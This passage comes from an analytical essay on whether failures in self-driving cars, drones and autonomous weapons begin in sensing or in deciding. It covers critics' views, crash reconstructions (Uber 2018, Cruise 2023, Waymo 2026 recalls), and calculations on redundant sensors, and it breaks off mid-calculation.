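Cummings's objection also applies when the data are good. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, she writes that "probabilistic estimates do not approximate judgment under uncertainty". A network can estimate the probability that an oncoming car will turn, but judgement includes assessing whether that estimate is good enough to act on, and Cummings thinks current systems can't do this. She cites a robotaxi that hit a bus after its software rejected lidar data that correctly showed the bus. The car in the earlier fog example had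 a similar problem, because it couldn't assess how reliable its sensor was.

The point about trust is stronger than Cummings's claim that machine learning "fundamentally" lacks top-down reasoning, which she made about the systems of 2021. Some of her newer evidence is also dated. In *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* (2026), she argues that generative AI is unfit for weapons partly because it can't reliably do mathematics or reason about space. Her evidence on spatial reasoning includes tests of GPT-4, a 2023 model, and the best models have since become far better at mathematics.

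She also told Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026) that neural networks are "nondeterministic by design". This is true of chatbots that pick their words partly at random, but a trained object detector usually gives the same answer for an identical image. Its weakness is closer to the one Burton described, where a tiny change in the image produces a different answer.

Cummings doesn't think perception is a solved problem, either. In the same interview, she described driving cars at 40 mph towards an inflatable dummy a couple of hundred times. One driver-assistance system now on sale could not reliably detect the dummy.

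### Koopman on rare events

Koopman worries that the world contains too many rare situations for any training set to cover. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, he defines an edge case as anything under-represented in the training data, whether or not people would find it unusual. A person in a yellow raincoat is an edge case for a system trained only in dry weather. His team once found perception software that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because the training data had too few examples of them.

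How much additional data would help depends on how rare situations are distributed. Suppose, for illustration, that a car meets a dangerous rare situation every 1,000 miles on average. If there are 1,000 kinds, each occurring once in a million miles, the car will meet each kind about 200 times in 200 million miles. If there are a million kinds, each occurring once in a billion miles, the car will not meet about 82% of them in the same distance, and after that it will still meet a new kind about every 1,200 miles. Koopman believes that real roads are closer to the second case, a heavy-tailed distribution, but nobody has measured the real distribution well enough to settle the matter.

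Ordinary objects can also combine in unfamiliar ways. Koopman compares a person resting a hand on a fixed stop sign with a construction worker holding a stop sign on a pole. In both scenes, a perfect detector reports a person, a pole and a stop sign. At the fixed sign, the car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and drive on. At the worker's sign, it must stay stopped until the worker turns the sign to "slow". Better sensors might show whether the pole touches the ground, but the car's software must also connect that detail to the correct behaviour.

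He doubts that retraining always fixes such problems, and cites a school district that tried unsuccessfully to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. He speculates that end-to-end systems make unwanted behavior harder to remove. Robotaxi companies rely on remote staff to help with situations that the software can't resolve.

Koopman extends the argument to what he calls embodied AI, machine learning that acts on the physical world, as in robotaxis, medical devices and household robots. "There is a big misunderstanding that testing gets you safety," he told James (2026), in *Testing alone is not enough to improve embodied AI safety*. He wants developers to understand safety engineering, cybersecurity and human behaviour as well as machine learning.

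He also rejects the idea that safety means minimizing average harm. In *Embodied AI Safety*, Koopman proposes a set of constraints that a robot must meet all at once. A robotaxi fleet that causes fewer deaths than human drivers could still be unacceptable if it blocks fire engines or, in his hypothetical example from *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, hits a child on a sled because its training data contained no sleds. This is partly a disagreement about values, and crash statistics can't resolve it. His other concern about averages is factual. Human drivers make different mistakes, while a thousand cars with the same software may all make the same one on the same day, as he told Yoshida, in *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*

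### Sharkey on combatants and civilians

Noel Sharkey, an emeritus professor of artificial intelligence and robotics at the University of Sheffield, is one of the best-known critics of Arkin's proposal for armed robots. The laws of war require attackers to distinguish combatants from civilians. In *The Evitability of Autonomous Robot Warfare* (2012), Sharkey argues that a robot's sensors may be able to detect that something is a person but not much more. Programmers also have no usable definition of a civilian, because the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines civilians only as people who are not combatants.

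Sharkey's deeper objection would apply even to a robot with perfect sensors, because soldiers also use common sense and their understanding of other people to work out what someone is doing and why. His examples are children forced to carry empty rifles and insurgents burying their dead. A sharper image would show the rifles and the armed men more clearly, which could make an attack more likely.

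The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence was more optimistic. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* identifies mistaken target recognition as the leading cause of inadvertent attacks in combat, and argues that more accurate recognition could save civilians. This judgement covers only well-tested weapons whose use a human commander has authorized. The commission and Sharkey could both be right, since better recognition might prevent an attack on an airliner mistaken for a fighter jet even if it didn't help a robot understand a funeral.

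Even the gains in recognition may not carry over from one war to another. According to ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), software trained in one setting can give confident but wrong answers in another, and operators can't be relied on to notice in time.

### Whether machines can learn judgement

The best reply to Cummings, Koopman and Sharkey is that judgement can be learned from enough data. Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy argued in October 2025 that human values are extremely hard to write as code and easier to learn from examples. A car might have to choose between driving through a large puddle and briefly using the oncoming lane. No sensor measures which is better, but people often make such choices, and recordings of their driving show what they chose. Nebot and Berrio Perez go further and argue that later training could make cars safer than people.

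If Elluswamy is right, what Cummings calls top-down reasoning is a set of expectations that a network can learn. Suppose a camera captures a patch of red behind some leaves, and the patch is three times as likely to look that way if it belongs to a stop sign as if it belongs to an advert. Bayes' rule multiplies this ratio by how common the two things are in that place:

$$\frac{P(\text{sign} \mid \text{patch})}{P(\text{advert} \mid \text{patch})} = 3 \times \frac{P(\text{sign})}{P(\text{advert})}$$

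At a junction where stop signs are 20 times as common as red adverts, the odds are 60 to 1 that the patch is a stop sign. On a shopping street where adverts are 20 times as common as stop signs, the odds are about 7 to 1 that it isn't. A network trained on enough streets can learn these expectations without anyone programming them. It might learn the difference between Koopman's two stop signs in the same way.

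This reply is weakest where examples are scarce. Drivers routinely make millions of choices about puddles but very few about people trapped under cars, and hardly any battlefield recordings reliably label who was a civilian. Developers hope that foundation models, large networks trained on very broad data, will supply general knowledge that driving records lack. USC Viterbi's *When Self-Driving Trucks Don't Know What They Don't Know* (2025), which reports on a research workshop about this idea, identifies overconfidence as a big problem for AI in safety-critical systems.

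Koopman says companies have spent tens of billions of dollars learning that they can't collect every edge case. He accepts that they only need to cover enough of them to make the remaining risk tolerable, but he thinks that is at least a decade away, if it is possible at all. His disagreement with Elluswamy is therefore largely about how fast learning will reduce the risk. Even if a car learned good judgement, safety engineers would still need evidence that it had.

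### The factual questions in dispute

Evidence could settle much of the disagreement between the optimists and their critics. They differ on these questions:

- When a robot makes a dangerous mistake, how often had its perception software already detected the danger? The more often it had, the less better sensors will help.
- Do different sensors miss the same object at the same time? If they rarely do, combining them could close much of the gap that Lala calculated.
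- How quickly do unfamiliar situations become rarer as training data grows, and can a robot recognize one when it meets it?
- How much of a learned controller's behaviour can engineers prove safe before anyone uses it?
- Do robots that decide alone injure fewer people than human drivers, or than robots under human supervision, in the same places and conditions?

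## Do failures begin in sensing or in deciding?

A driverless car records what its software detected and when, so investigators can often tell whether it had detected a danger before it did the wrong thing. They have published detailed reconstructions of two serious crashes, involving an Uber test car in 2018 and a Cruise robotaxi in 2023. The evidence on Waymo's 2026 recalls is less detailed, because much of it consists of a few sentences the company wrote for the regulator. In these cases, the cars had usually detected something in time to avoid harm. The failures that followed varied a lot, and some were still failures of perception.

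### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide, lit road in Tempe, Arizona. Hers was the first recorded pedestrian death in a collision with a self-driving car. The car was a Volvo SUV to which Uber had added one lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras. It was doing about 44 mph in a 45 mph zone, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The NTSB found that the system had reported no sensor failures during the trip. Its logs show how the software interpreted Herzberg in the last six seconds before the impact.

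| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between stationary and along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
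| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's way | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Recognizes an emergency, holds back braking for 1 s |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alarm, plans to slow gently |

The radar detected Herzberg when the car was about 350 ft (107 m) away. In the recording from the car's forward camera, she becomes visible only about 2 s before impact, so radar and lidar gave the software about 3.6 s more warning than that camera did, which is the benefit their supporters claim.

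The software made very little use of that time. It predicted an object's path from its recent positions and the typical goal for its label. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, would probably continue along the lane. But whenever the label changed, the software discarded the earlier positions and so had no measured speed for the object. Herzberg was walking across the road, yet with each new label the software either assumed she was standing still or predicted she would move along the next lane. At 1.5 s before impact, it planned to steer around her as a stationary object. By 1.2 s she had walked further into the lane, and the plan no longer worked.

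Uber limited the system's braking to 7 m/s² and didn't let the deceleration rise faster than 5 m/s³, so the brakes took 1.4 s to reach the limit. Under those rules, stopping from 44 mph takes about 41 m, which the car covers in 2.1 s at that speed. The software had been tracking Herzberg for 3.5 s when the car passed the last point where it could have stopped for her.

A steady, correct label would probably have helped, because the software could predict a path across the road for someone it continuously classified as a pedestrian. It never classified Herzberg as one. According to the NTSB, Uber had not designed the system to allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber's fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times, and its operators told investigators that they occasionally met such people. Uber had trained the operators for this but had not built that knowledge into the software.

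The one-second delay in braking was also deliberate. Uber was worried that false alarms would make its cars brake hard unnecessarily, so when the system detected an emergency, it waited one second to check the hazard or let the operator take over. It gave the operator no warning during that second. If the car could no longer avoid a crash after the delay without exceeding its braking limits, it only slowed gently and sounded an alarm, rather than braking hard to make the impact less severe.

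Tempe police estimated that the SUV could brake at about 9 m/s² on that road. If it had braked that hard as soon as the system recognized the emergency, and the braking force had taken 0.2 s to build up, it would have reached Herzberg at about 14 mph instead of 39 mph. She would also have had a little longer to get out of the way.

This was in a sense a planning failure, but Uber delayed braking because it didn't trust its own perception software. This is the trade-off between misses and false alarms that Fränzle and Hein calculated. With fewer false alarms, Uber would have had less reason for the delay.

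The SUV also had Volvo's emergency braking system, which used radar and a camera. Uber's system switched this off whenever Uber's was driving, partly because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and might have interfered. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, and its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors and had an interest in the result, but Thatcham Research, a British test centre, tested the same model of car with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed down a lot before hitting it. If left on, Volvo's system would probably have protected Herzberg better than Uber's despite its much simpler sensors, because it was allowed to brake.

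The operator might have prevented the crash too. She was streaming a television show on her phone and had looked down for a third of the time the car was moving. She last looked down about 6 s before the impact and looked up about 1 s before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least slow down. It also blamed Uber, which had cut the crew from two people to one and rarely checked what operators were doing, though it had the means to.

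Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes and to brake hard even when braking can only make a collision less severe. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told investigators that the revised software would have identified Herzberg and begun braking more than 4 s before the impact. If that is right, the car's sensors had gathered enough information to save her. But Uber knew the details of the crash by then, so its claim is weak evidence that the new software would handle other unusual pedestrians.

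### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her in front of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi ran over her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 ft (6 m) while trying to pull over. Cruise (2024) published an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Koopman (2024) combined the firms' timelines in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* and judged the car more harshly than they had.

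The robotaxi had been tracking the woman, correctly labelled as a pedestrian, for about 30 seconds before she stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of a junction, against the signal. The car had just pulled away from a green light. It predicted that she would be out of its lane before it arrived, and it sped up from about 5.5 mph to 13.5 mph as she crossed. The prediction was correct, but Koopman argues that the decision was still wrong because California law requires a driver approaching someone in a crosswalk to take care and slow down, or do whatever else is needed to protect them.

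She then stopped in the next lane, with oncoming traffic in front of her and the Nissan approaching from the side. About 4.8 s before the robotaxi hit her, its forecasts for the woman and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between them. The planner checked whether either of them would get in the robotaxi's way and found that neither would. It didn't account for the possibility that they might hit each other, or for what might happen next.

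According to Exponent, the car was accurately detecting, classifying and tracking both of them at this point. Its forecast even contained a warning, but the car continued to accelerate. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that good enough perception guarantees correct decisions, unless accelerating was the right decision.

The Nissan struck the woman at about 22 mph, 2.9 s before the robotaxi did. The robotaxi was travelling at 17.6 mph and held that speed for more than a second before accelerating slightly. Its perception then got worse, and the software lost track of her, found her and lost her again as she tumbled over the Nissan's bonnet and roof. She landed in the robotaxi's lane 0.78 s before it reached her. The robotaxi sent its first braking command 0.25 s before impact, because it had detected something in the road ahead, and hit her at 18.6 mph.

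Exponent concluded that the robotaxi might not have been able to avoid her even if it had reacted to the first collision. This doesn't fit well with its own calculation that a braking command 0.78 s before impact would have prevented contact. The Nissan hit her 2.1 s before that point, which is long compared with a computer's reaction time.

Exponent also thought that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her. It allowed 2 to 3 s to react to an unexpected hazard at night, and 1.1 to 1.2 s to brake to a stop. The robotaxi travelled about 23 m between the two collisions. A driver going at a steady 17.6 mph who reacted to the first collision in 2 s would have covered about 16 m before braking and a little over 4 m while braking, stopping about 3 m short of her. A driver who took 3 s would have hit her before braking. On these figures, a driver who saw the first collision and reacted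 within about 2.4 s could have avoided the second.

The dragging was a different kind of failure, and perception played a much larger part in it. When the car hit the woman, she was so close to its front that the lidars used for tracking could detect only her raised leg. The collision software relied on her last tracked position, which was wrong, and placed her at the side of the car. The car would have made an emergency stop after a frontal collision, but its rules for a side collision required it to pull over into the outermost lane.

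The vehicle was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so it did not classify its location as a place to stop. It came to rest 1.78 s after hitting her and set off again 0.05 s later.

The car reached 7.7 mph with the woman trapped underneath. Her body resisted the movement and made a front wheel spin, which eventually led the software to register a degraded state, as if the car had a mechanical problem. The car then correctly stopped, without ever detecting that she was trapped. According to Koopman, it might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 ft (30 m).

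Better-placed sensors might well have prevented this part. The area just in front of the car and underneath it was largely hidden from its lidars, and a sensor covering that area could have located her. But a side camera did show her feet and lower legs from the collision until the final stop, and the software briefly detected the legs without identifying or tracking them. The car also detected that it had hit something. Exponent accepts that an alert human driver would have realized this and would not have driven on without finding out what it was.

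A more cautious rule would have made up for the poor estimate. Cruise's collision software treated everything that wasn't a vehicle as a pedestrian, so it was already responding as though the car had struck a person, but its rules still allowed the car to move after a side collision. Koopman argues that the car should at least have waited for remote staff to approve any further movement. The staff connected within about 5 s of the impact and found the car already pulling over.

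Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. Every component apparently worked as Cruise had designed it to, so Koopman treats the crash as evidence against the industry's emphasis on sensor coverage and quick reactions. In his words, "sensors and fast reactions only present the possibility of safety." California suspended Cruise's driverless permit three weeks after the crash, accusing the company of failing to tell regulators about the dragging.

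### Waymo's flooded road

Waymo's first recall of 2026 over how its driving software responds to road conditions looks much more like a failure in deciding. On 20 April, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road in San Antonio, Texas. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected flood water that might be too deep to drive through and "proceeded at reduced speed". The flood swept it away, The Washington Times (2026) reported, but nobody was hurt.

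Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles over the defect. ABC7 News' *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* (2026) quotes Waymo as saying that on faster roads the car "may slow but not stop" when it detects floodwater.

Cameras and lidar can detect the surface of muddy water but generally not the road beneath it, so the car probably couldn't tell how deep the flood was. A sensor that measured the water's depth would have been useful, but the car could have stayed safe without one by stopping and waiting or turning round.

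Slowing down is the right response to a large puddle, but it is not a safe compromise between stopping and driving on when the water may be deep. A car that enters a fast-flowing flood at 15 mph is in about as much danger as one that enters at 30. If stopping needlessly causes 1 unit of harm and driving into deep water causes 1,000, the car should stop whenever the chance of deep water is above about 1 in 1,000. A car that has labelled the water as possibly impassable must put the chance well above that. The harm figures are made up, but the conclusion would hold even if they changed a lot.

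NHTSA's (2026) acknowledgment of the recall lists both the fifth and sixth generations of Waymo's driving system as affected. The sixth generation has the new cameras, lidars and radars whose range and resolution Waymo has promoted. Evidently the company didn't expect the better sensors to prevent the problem. Its immediate response was to change the operating domain by restricting where and when the cars could drive if there was a high risk of flooding on faster roads. A permanent remedy was still in development when NHTSA wrote. In May, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

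### Waymo and freeway construction zones

The second recall is harder to classify. In spring 2026, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into parts of freeways closed for construction. Waymo stopped freeway rides in May and recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June. The federal filing described more than a dozen of these incidents (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

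In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), dated 17 June, Waymo gave two explanations for its cars entering freeway construction zones, joined by "and/or". The first is that the car was "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". This would be a planning error if, for example, the car detected the cones but rated merging into fast traffic as more dangerous than continuing past them. The second is that the car failed to recognize the construction zone. Waymo used the same wording when it filed again with NHTSA on 2 July, so the public record doesn't show how many incursions had each cause.

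Even if the second explanation is right, the sensors may have detected everything. A car can detect every cone, sign and lorry and still not recognize that together they mean the lane is closed. Koopman's example of a worker holding a stop sign is similar. Whether we call this a perception failure depends on whether "what is around the car" includes what the objects mean.

Waymo's cars returned to freeways in July with a fix, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026). On 5 November, three of them entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another Waymo tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles during a traffic break, in which officers slow all the traffic behind them. Potter describes a video in which an officer swerves in front of the car to make it slow down.

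California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November and announced the order six days later. A spokesman called the cars an "imminent hazard" because they kept entering construction zones where people were working (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Waymo replied that the Route 101 incidents had caused no injuries or collisions. It also suspended freeway rides in its other markets, but said it would keep testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

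The July fix clearly didn't solve the problem, but we can't tell from the recurrence which of Waymo's two explanations was right. Waymo might have corrected the car's priorities while recognition continued to fail, or it might have improved recognition for the closures it knew about before the car encountered one that looked different. According to CBS News, California won't reconsider until Waymo shows that its cars can both detect and properly respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

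The traffic break is a little more informative. The car presumably detected the patrol vehicles, since it tried to get past them. It either failed to understand what they were doing or gave it too little weight, as some of the cars that passed stopped school buses may have done. At the construction closure, three cars made the same mistake in the same place, which is what Koopman worries a fleet with identical software will do.

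An analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling, so none of this means that its driving is getting worse overall. But a fleet can crash less often and still keep making one particular dangerous mistake.

### Which perception errors matter

In the Uber crash, a wrong label was disastrous because the software discarded an object's history whenever its label changed. In the Cruise crash, the software also kept losing the correct label, but Exponent concluded that this did not affect what the car did after the collision. The harm in that case resulted from an error in position.

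One way to measure how much a perception error matters is to compare what the planner does with the estimate it has and what it would do with a perfect one. Let s be the true scene, ŝ the car's estimate of it, π(ŝ) the action that the planner chooses from that estimate, and C the cost of an action in the true scene. The cost of the perception error is then

$$E = C(\pi(\hat{s}), s) - C(\pi(s), s)$$

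If the car would brake the same way with or without the error, E is zero, even if the estimate scores poorly on a detection benchmark.

Suppose the cyclist is 40 m ahead of a car doing 40 mph. The car needs 32 m to stop, including half a second to react, and its sensor always overestimates distance by 5 m. If its planner brakes as soon as it detects her, the error makes no difference, and the car stops 8 m short of her. A second car with the same sensor and error might have a planner that waits to brake until the estimated distance falls to 32 m. She is then only 27 m away, and if she stays in the road, the car hits her at about 19 mph.

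This is a reason to be careful with detection scores. Reducing the average distance error from 5 m to 4 m may not help the first planner at all and may not help the second enough. Braking with a larger safety margin could be cheaper and more effective than a better sensor, though passengers would notice more needless braking.

Kaul and colleagues found that 65% to 93% of perception errors in recorded driving weren't critical. The remaining 7% to 35% is not an estimate of the share of crashes that begin in perception, because most errors in recorded driving happen when little is at stake, and crashes are not a random sample of those moments. Even if 99% of perception errors were harmless, the other 1% could cause most of the crashes.

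The planner can also choose badly when the estimate is perfect. If a* is the best action available in the true scene, the cost of the planning error is

$$D = C(\pi(s), s) - C(a^*, s)$$

E plus D is the total harm that a better system could have avoided. In the seconds before the Nissan hit the pedestrian in San Francisco, E was apparently close to zero, so any fault in the robotaxi's behaviour counts towards D.

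### Why the blame doesn't divide into percentages

The share of harm that investigators attribute to perception depends on whether they imagine repairing perception or decision-making first, so calculating E and D for every crash and adding them up would not give a single answer.

In Tempe, better perception would probably have prevented the collision even with Uber's braking rules, because the car would have predicted Herzberg's path in time to slow down normally. Better decision rules would probably have prevented it too, even with the muddled labels, because the car could have slowed down for an object it couldn't identify.

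| | Uber's decision rules | More cautious decision rules |
|---|---|---|
| **Uber's perception** | Collision | Probably no collision |
| **Better perception** | Probably no collision | No collision |

Repairing either perception or the decision rules would prevent the collision, so whichever we repair first gets 100% of the blame. The formulas above attribute the collision entirely to perception because they measure the planning error after perfecting the estimate.

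The Shapley value, a standard method in game theory for dividing credit, averages each repair's contribution over every order in which the repairs could be made. Here it gives each repair 50%, but it would do the same for any crash that either repair alone would have prevented, so the split reflects nothing specific to Tempe. The shares depend only on how many such repairs we count. Perception's share falls from 50% to a third if we add an attentive operator, and to a quarter if we also add Volvo's braking system.

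The boundary between sensing and deciding is not always clear. Uber's software discarded an object's history, which made the car misjudge how Herzberg was moving. That sounds like a perception failure, but the NTSB describes it as part of how the system predicted paths. The Cruise car's map error does not clearly belong to either sensing or planning, and Exponent wrote that it was "not possible to assign a single root cause" to that crash. An end-to-end car may have no separate estimate of its surroundings to examine.

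The sample is also a problem because investigators look closely at crashes that injure people or embarrass regulators, and there are only a handful of detailed public reports. When a lidar detects someone in the dark and prevents a crash, no one writes a report, so this kind of evidence leaves out nearly all the successes of better sensing. Cases where the sensors never registered the danger are also harder to recognize from a car's own logs. If the sample consisted of the crashes that camera-only Teslas have had in glare and fog, sensing would look like a much bigger part of the problem.

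A more useful count would start from a random sample of a fleet's dangerous mistakes, including those that hurt nobody. Engineers could replay each one in simulation with corrected perception, with a corrected decision rule, and with both. Some mistakes would disappear only with better perception, some only with better decisions, some with either, some only with both, and some not at all. A developer could use the share in each group to decide where to spend its money. Companies such as Waymo have the logs to do this.

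## Do extra sensors fail independently?

Adding a second sensor is the obvious way to catch what perception software misses with the first. If two sensing channels fail independently, each with probability 0.0001 in a given hour, the chance that both fail in that hour is 0.0001 × 0.0001 = 0.00000001, or once in 100 million hours.

This multiplication is valid only if the channels fail independently. A common-cause failure is a single event, such as fog or a software error, that disables several channels together. In 1975 the nuclear engineer Karl Fleming proposed a simple way to allow for such events, now known as the beta-factor model. If p is the probability that one channel fails, and β is the share of its failures that also disable the other channel, the probability of losing both is

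$$P = \big((1-\beta)\,p\big)^2 + \beta p$$

With β at 5%, P is about 0.000005, or once in 200,000 hours, which is about 500 times the rate from the first calculation. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so a third channel with the same weakness would hardly help, while halving β would halve the risk. A β of 5% isn't especially pessimistic, since IEC 61508, the general standard for safety electronics, uses values from 1% to 10% for sensors, depending on how well designers separate the channels.

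Lala's limit for a daylight highway is one miss in 18 million decisions. Two independent channels that each miss 0.01% of the time would both miss once in 100 million decisions, well inside that limit. If they shared 5% of their misses (β = 0.05), they would both miss once in 200,000 decisions, 90 times too often. Whether Weast's proposal to close the gap with two channels works therefore depends almost entirely on β.

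### Two sensors in the same fog

Fog can make sensors fail together even if neither has any effect on the other. Suppose that a camera and a lidar both have the miss rates of the sensor in the earlier fog example (0.1% in clear air, 10% in fog, and about 0.6% overall with fog 5% of the time), and that within each kind of weather their misses are independent. Multiplying the two averages predicts that both will miss the same person about once in 28,000 encounters. The true figure is

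$$0.95 \times 0.001^2 + 0.05 \times 0.1^2 \approx 0.0005$$

or once in 2,000, which is 14 times higher. Almost all the joint misses happen in fog.

If a crude radar that misses 5% of people in every kind of weather replaced the lidar, its average miss rate would be more than eight times the lidar's. Yet the camera and radar would both miss someone only about once in 3,400 encounters. A worse sensor can be more useful than a better one if it doesn't share the camera's weaknesses. This is the main argument for mixing types of sensor, and a benchmark that scores each sensor separately won't measure the benefit.

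Sensors that use different physics can still fail from a shared cause. They can share a power supply, a clock or a mounting that a minor collision knocks out of line. Their detectors may have learned from the same labelled scenes, and so may have the same gaps. The Uber car in Tempe had three types of sensor, but the same flawed software interpreted their readings.

Rain and dirt can impair all the cameras on a camera-only car at once, and an empty robotaxi has nobody on board to notice a smeared windscreen. Tesla launched its unsupervised robotaxi service in an eighth city, San Antonio, on 9 November 2026. According to Teslarati's *Tesla exec hints at a wild fix for Robotaxi's biggest weather problem* (2026), Tesla's head of vehicle engineering has suggested clearing the glass in front of the cameras with lasers, though he gave no timetable.

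### Acting on either sensor or on both

A robot with two sensors needs a rule for when they disagree. Suppose a self-driving car has two sensors that each miss 1% of people and raise a false alarm on 1% of empty roads, and that their errors are independent. If the car brakes when either sensor reports someone, it misses a person only when both sensors do, which is 0.01% of the time, but it brakes needlessly on about 2% of empty roads. If it brakes only when both report someone, it misses about 2% of people and brakes needlessly on 0.01% of empty roads.

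The table also gives the average harm per approach, assuming, as in the earlier fog example, that someone is in the road on 1% of approaches, a needless stop causes 1 unit of harm and a collision causes 1,000.

| Rule for braking | Misses | False alarms | Average harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1% | 1% | 0.11 |
| Either of two | 0.01% | 1.99% | 0.02 |
| Both of two | 1.99% | 0.01% | 0.20 |
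| Any two of three | 0.03% | 0.03% | 0.003 |

A car that waits for both sensors to agree does almost twice as much harm as a car with one sensor, because requiring agreement reduces false alarms but increases misses, which are more harmful. Voting among three sensors reduces both kinds of error, but it relies heavily on the sensors failing independently. If they share 5% of their misses, the miss rate for a two-of-three vote rises from 0.03% to about 0.08%.

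Real systems usually combine confidence scores, or use a network that learns the combination from data, rather than counting votes like this. They still need a threshold, and the best setting depends on what the robot is about to do. A miss is the dangerous error in braking, but when a drone is deciding whether it has landed and can switch off its motors, wrongly detecting a landing is much worse than missing one.

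### Amazon's falling drones

In December 2024, two of Amazon's MK30 delivery drones crashed in light rain at the company's test site in Pendleton, Oregon, and one caught fire, according to Engadget's *Amazon puts its drone deliveries on hold following two crash incidents*. Bloomberg later obtained NTSB documents on the crashes. According to VICE's account of Bloomberg's findings, a software update had made the drones' lidar vulnerable to even light rain. The false readings caused the software to register each drone as landed while it was still in the air, and the software cut the power.

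The previous model, the MK27, had two metal prongs underneath, called squat switches, that confirmed contact with the ground. Amazon left them off the MK30. VICE suggests that Amazon may have wanted to save money, which Amazon denies, calling such claims "misleading" and "irresponsible". The MK30 also needs the switches less, because it drops parcels from about a dozen feet up instead of landing at the customer's home. But it still has to land eventually, and its software has to detect when it has landed.

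The switches would have been a good second channel for that decision. Drizzle that disrupts a laser's readings can't push in a metal prong, so requiring both signals before cutting the power would probably have kept the drones in the air. The MK27's design may still not have been safer overall, since switches have their own failures, such as sticking or breaking. Software could also have caught the error without new hardware by rejecting a reading that implied an impossibly fast descent, much as Burton proposed rejecting a detection that changes from a pedestrian to a road sign.

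Amazon paused commercial deliveries in Texas and Arizona while it changed the software. It said the crashes weren't the "primary reason" for the pause, and that it expects incidents like these in testing. Both drones had the same update and flew in the same rain, so a second drone gave no protection.

### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth as Qantas Flight 72 pitched nose-down twice without a command from its pilots. The movements injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and 9 of the 12 crew. The aircraft had three separate units to process air data, and two were working correctly. *In-flight Upset, 154 km West of Learmonth* (Australian Transport Safety Bureau, 2011) explains what happened.

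The third unit had begun to send brief bursts of false values, including values for the angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the oncoming air. If this angle gets too high, the wings lose lift, so the flight computers push the nose down. The real angle was about 2 degrees, but some of the false values were around 50.

Airbus had planned for a faulty unit. The computers normally used the average of the first two units' values, and compared each value with the median of all three. When one of the first two strayed too far from the median, the computers held the last good average for 1.2 s. If the bad value lasted more than a second, they ignored that unit for the rest of the flight. A single short spike therefore did no harm. But the computers accepted a second spike as real if it was present just as the 1.2 s ran out, as happened over Western Australia.

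All three main flight computers used the same algorithm, so all three had the same flaw. Taking the median of the three angles would have ignored the spike, because the median of 2, 2 and 50 is 2. The aircraft had enough correct data to keep flying level, but it dived because the algorithm mishandled bad data from one unit.

The investigators knew of no other such dive in more than 28 million flight hours on this family of aircraft. That extremely low rate is at least as much evidence for redundancy as against it. Sensor faults are also easier to detect on these aircraft than in driverless cars. Three units that measure the same angle should give nearly the same number, so a disagreement points to a fault. A car's camera and radar measure different things and often disagree even when both are working.

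### Tesla's case for cameras alone

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, argued on X in August 2025 that lidar and radar reduce safety because the car has to decide which sensor to trust when they contradict the cameras. The robotaxi that hit a bus after its software rejected correct lidar data shows that software can choose wrongly. So does Qantas 72, although the aircraft's sensors were all of the same type.

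Tesla began to remove radar from its cars in 2021. Andrej Karpathy, then its head of AI, gave some reasons in a talk that June. When a car ahead braked hard, the radar repeatedly lost it and found it again. Near a bridge over the road, the radar reported a stationary object, and the car slowed unnecessarily. Karpathy said Tesla's cameras had become good enough to do better without radar. Elon Musk made the same point in a post quoted in Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, writing that "radar actually reduced SNR" (the signal-to-noise ratio).

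A small calculation shows when this can be true. Suppose a camera estimates how far to one side a pedestrian is with a typical error of 0.2 m, and a radar with its coarser resolution has an error of 0.6 m. If the software gives the camera a weight w and the radar the remaining 1 − w, and the errors are independent, the combined error σ satisfies

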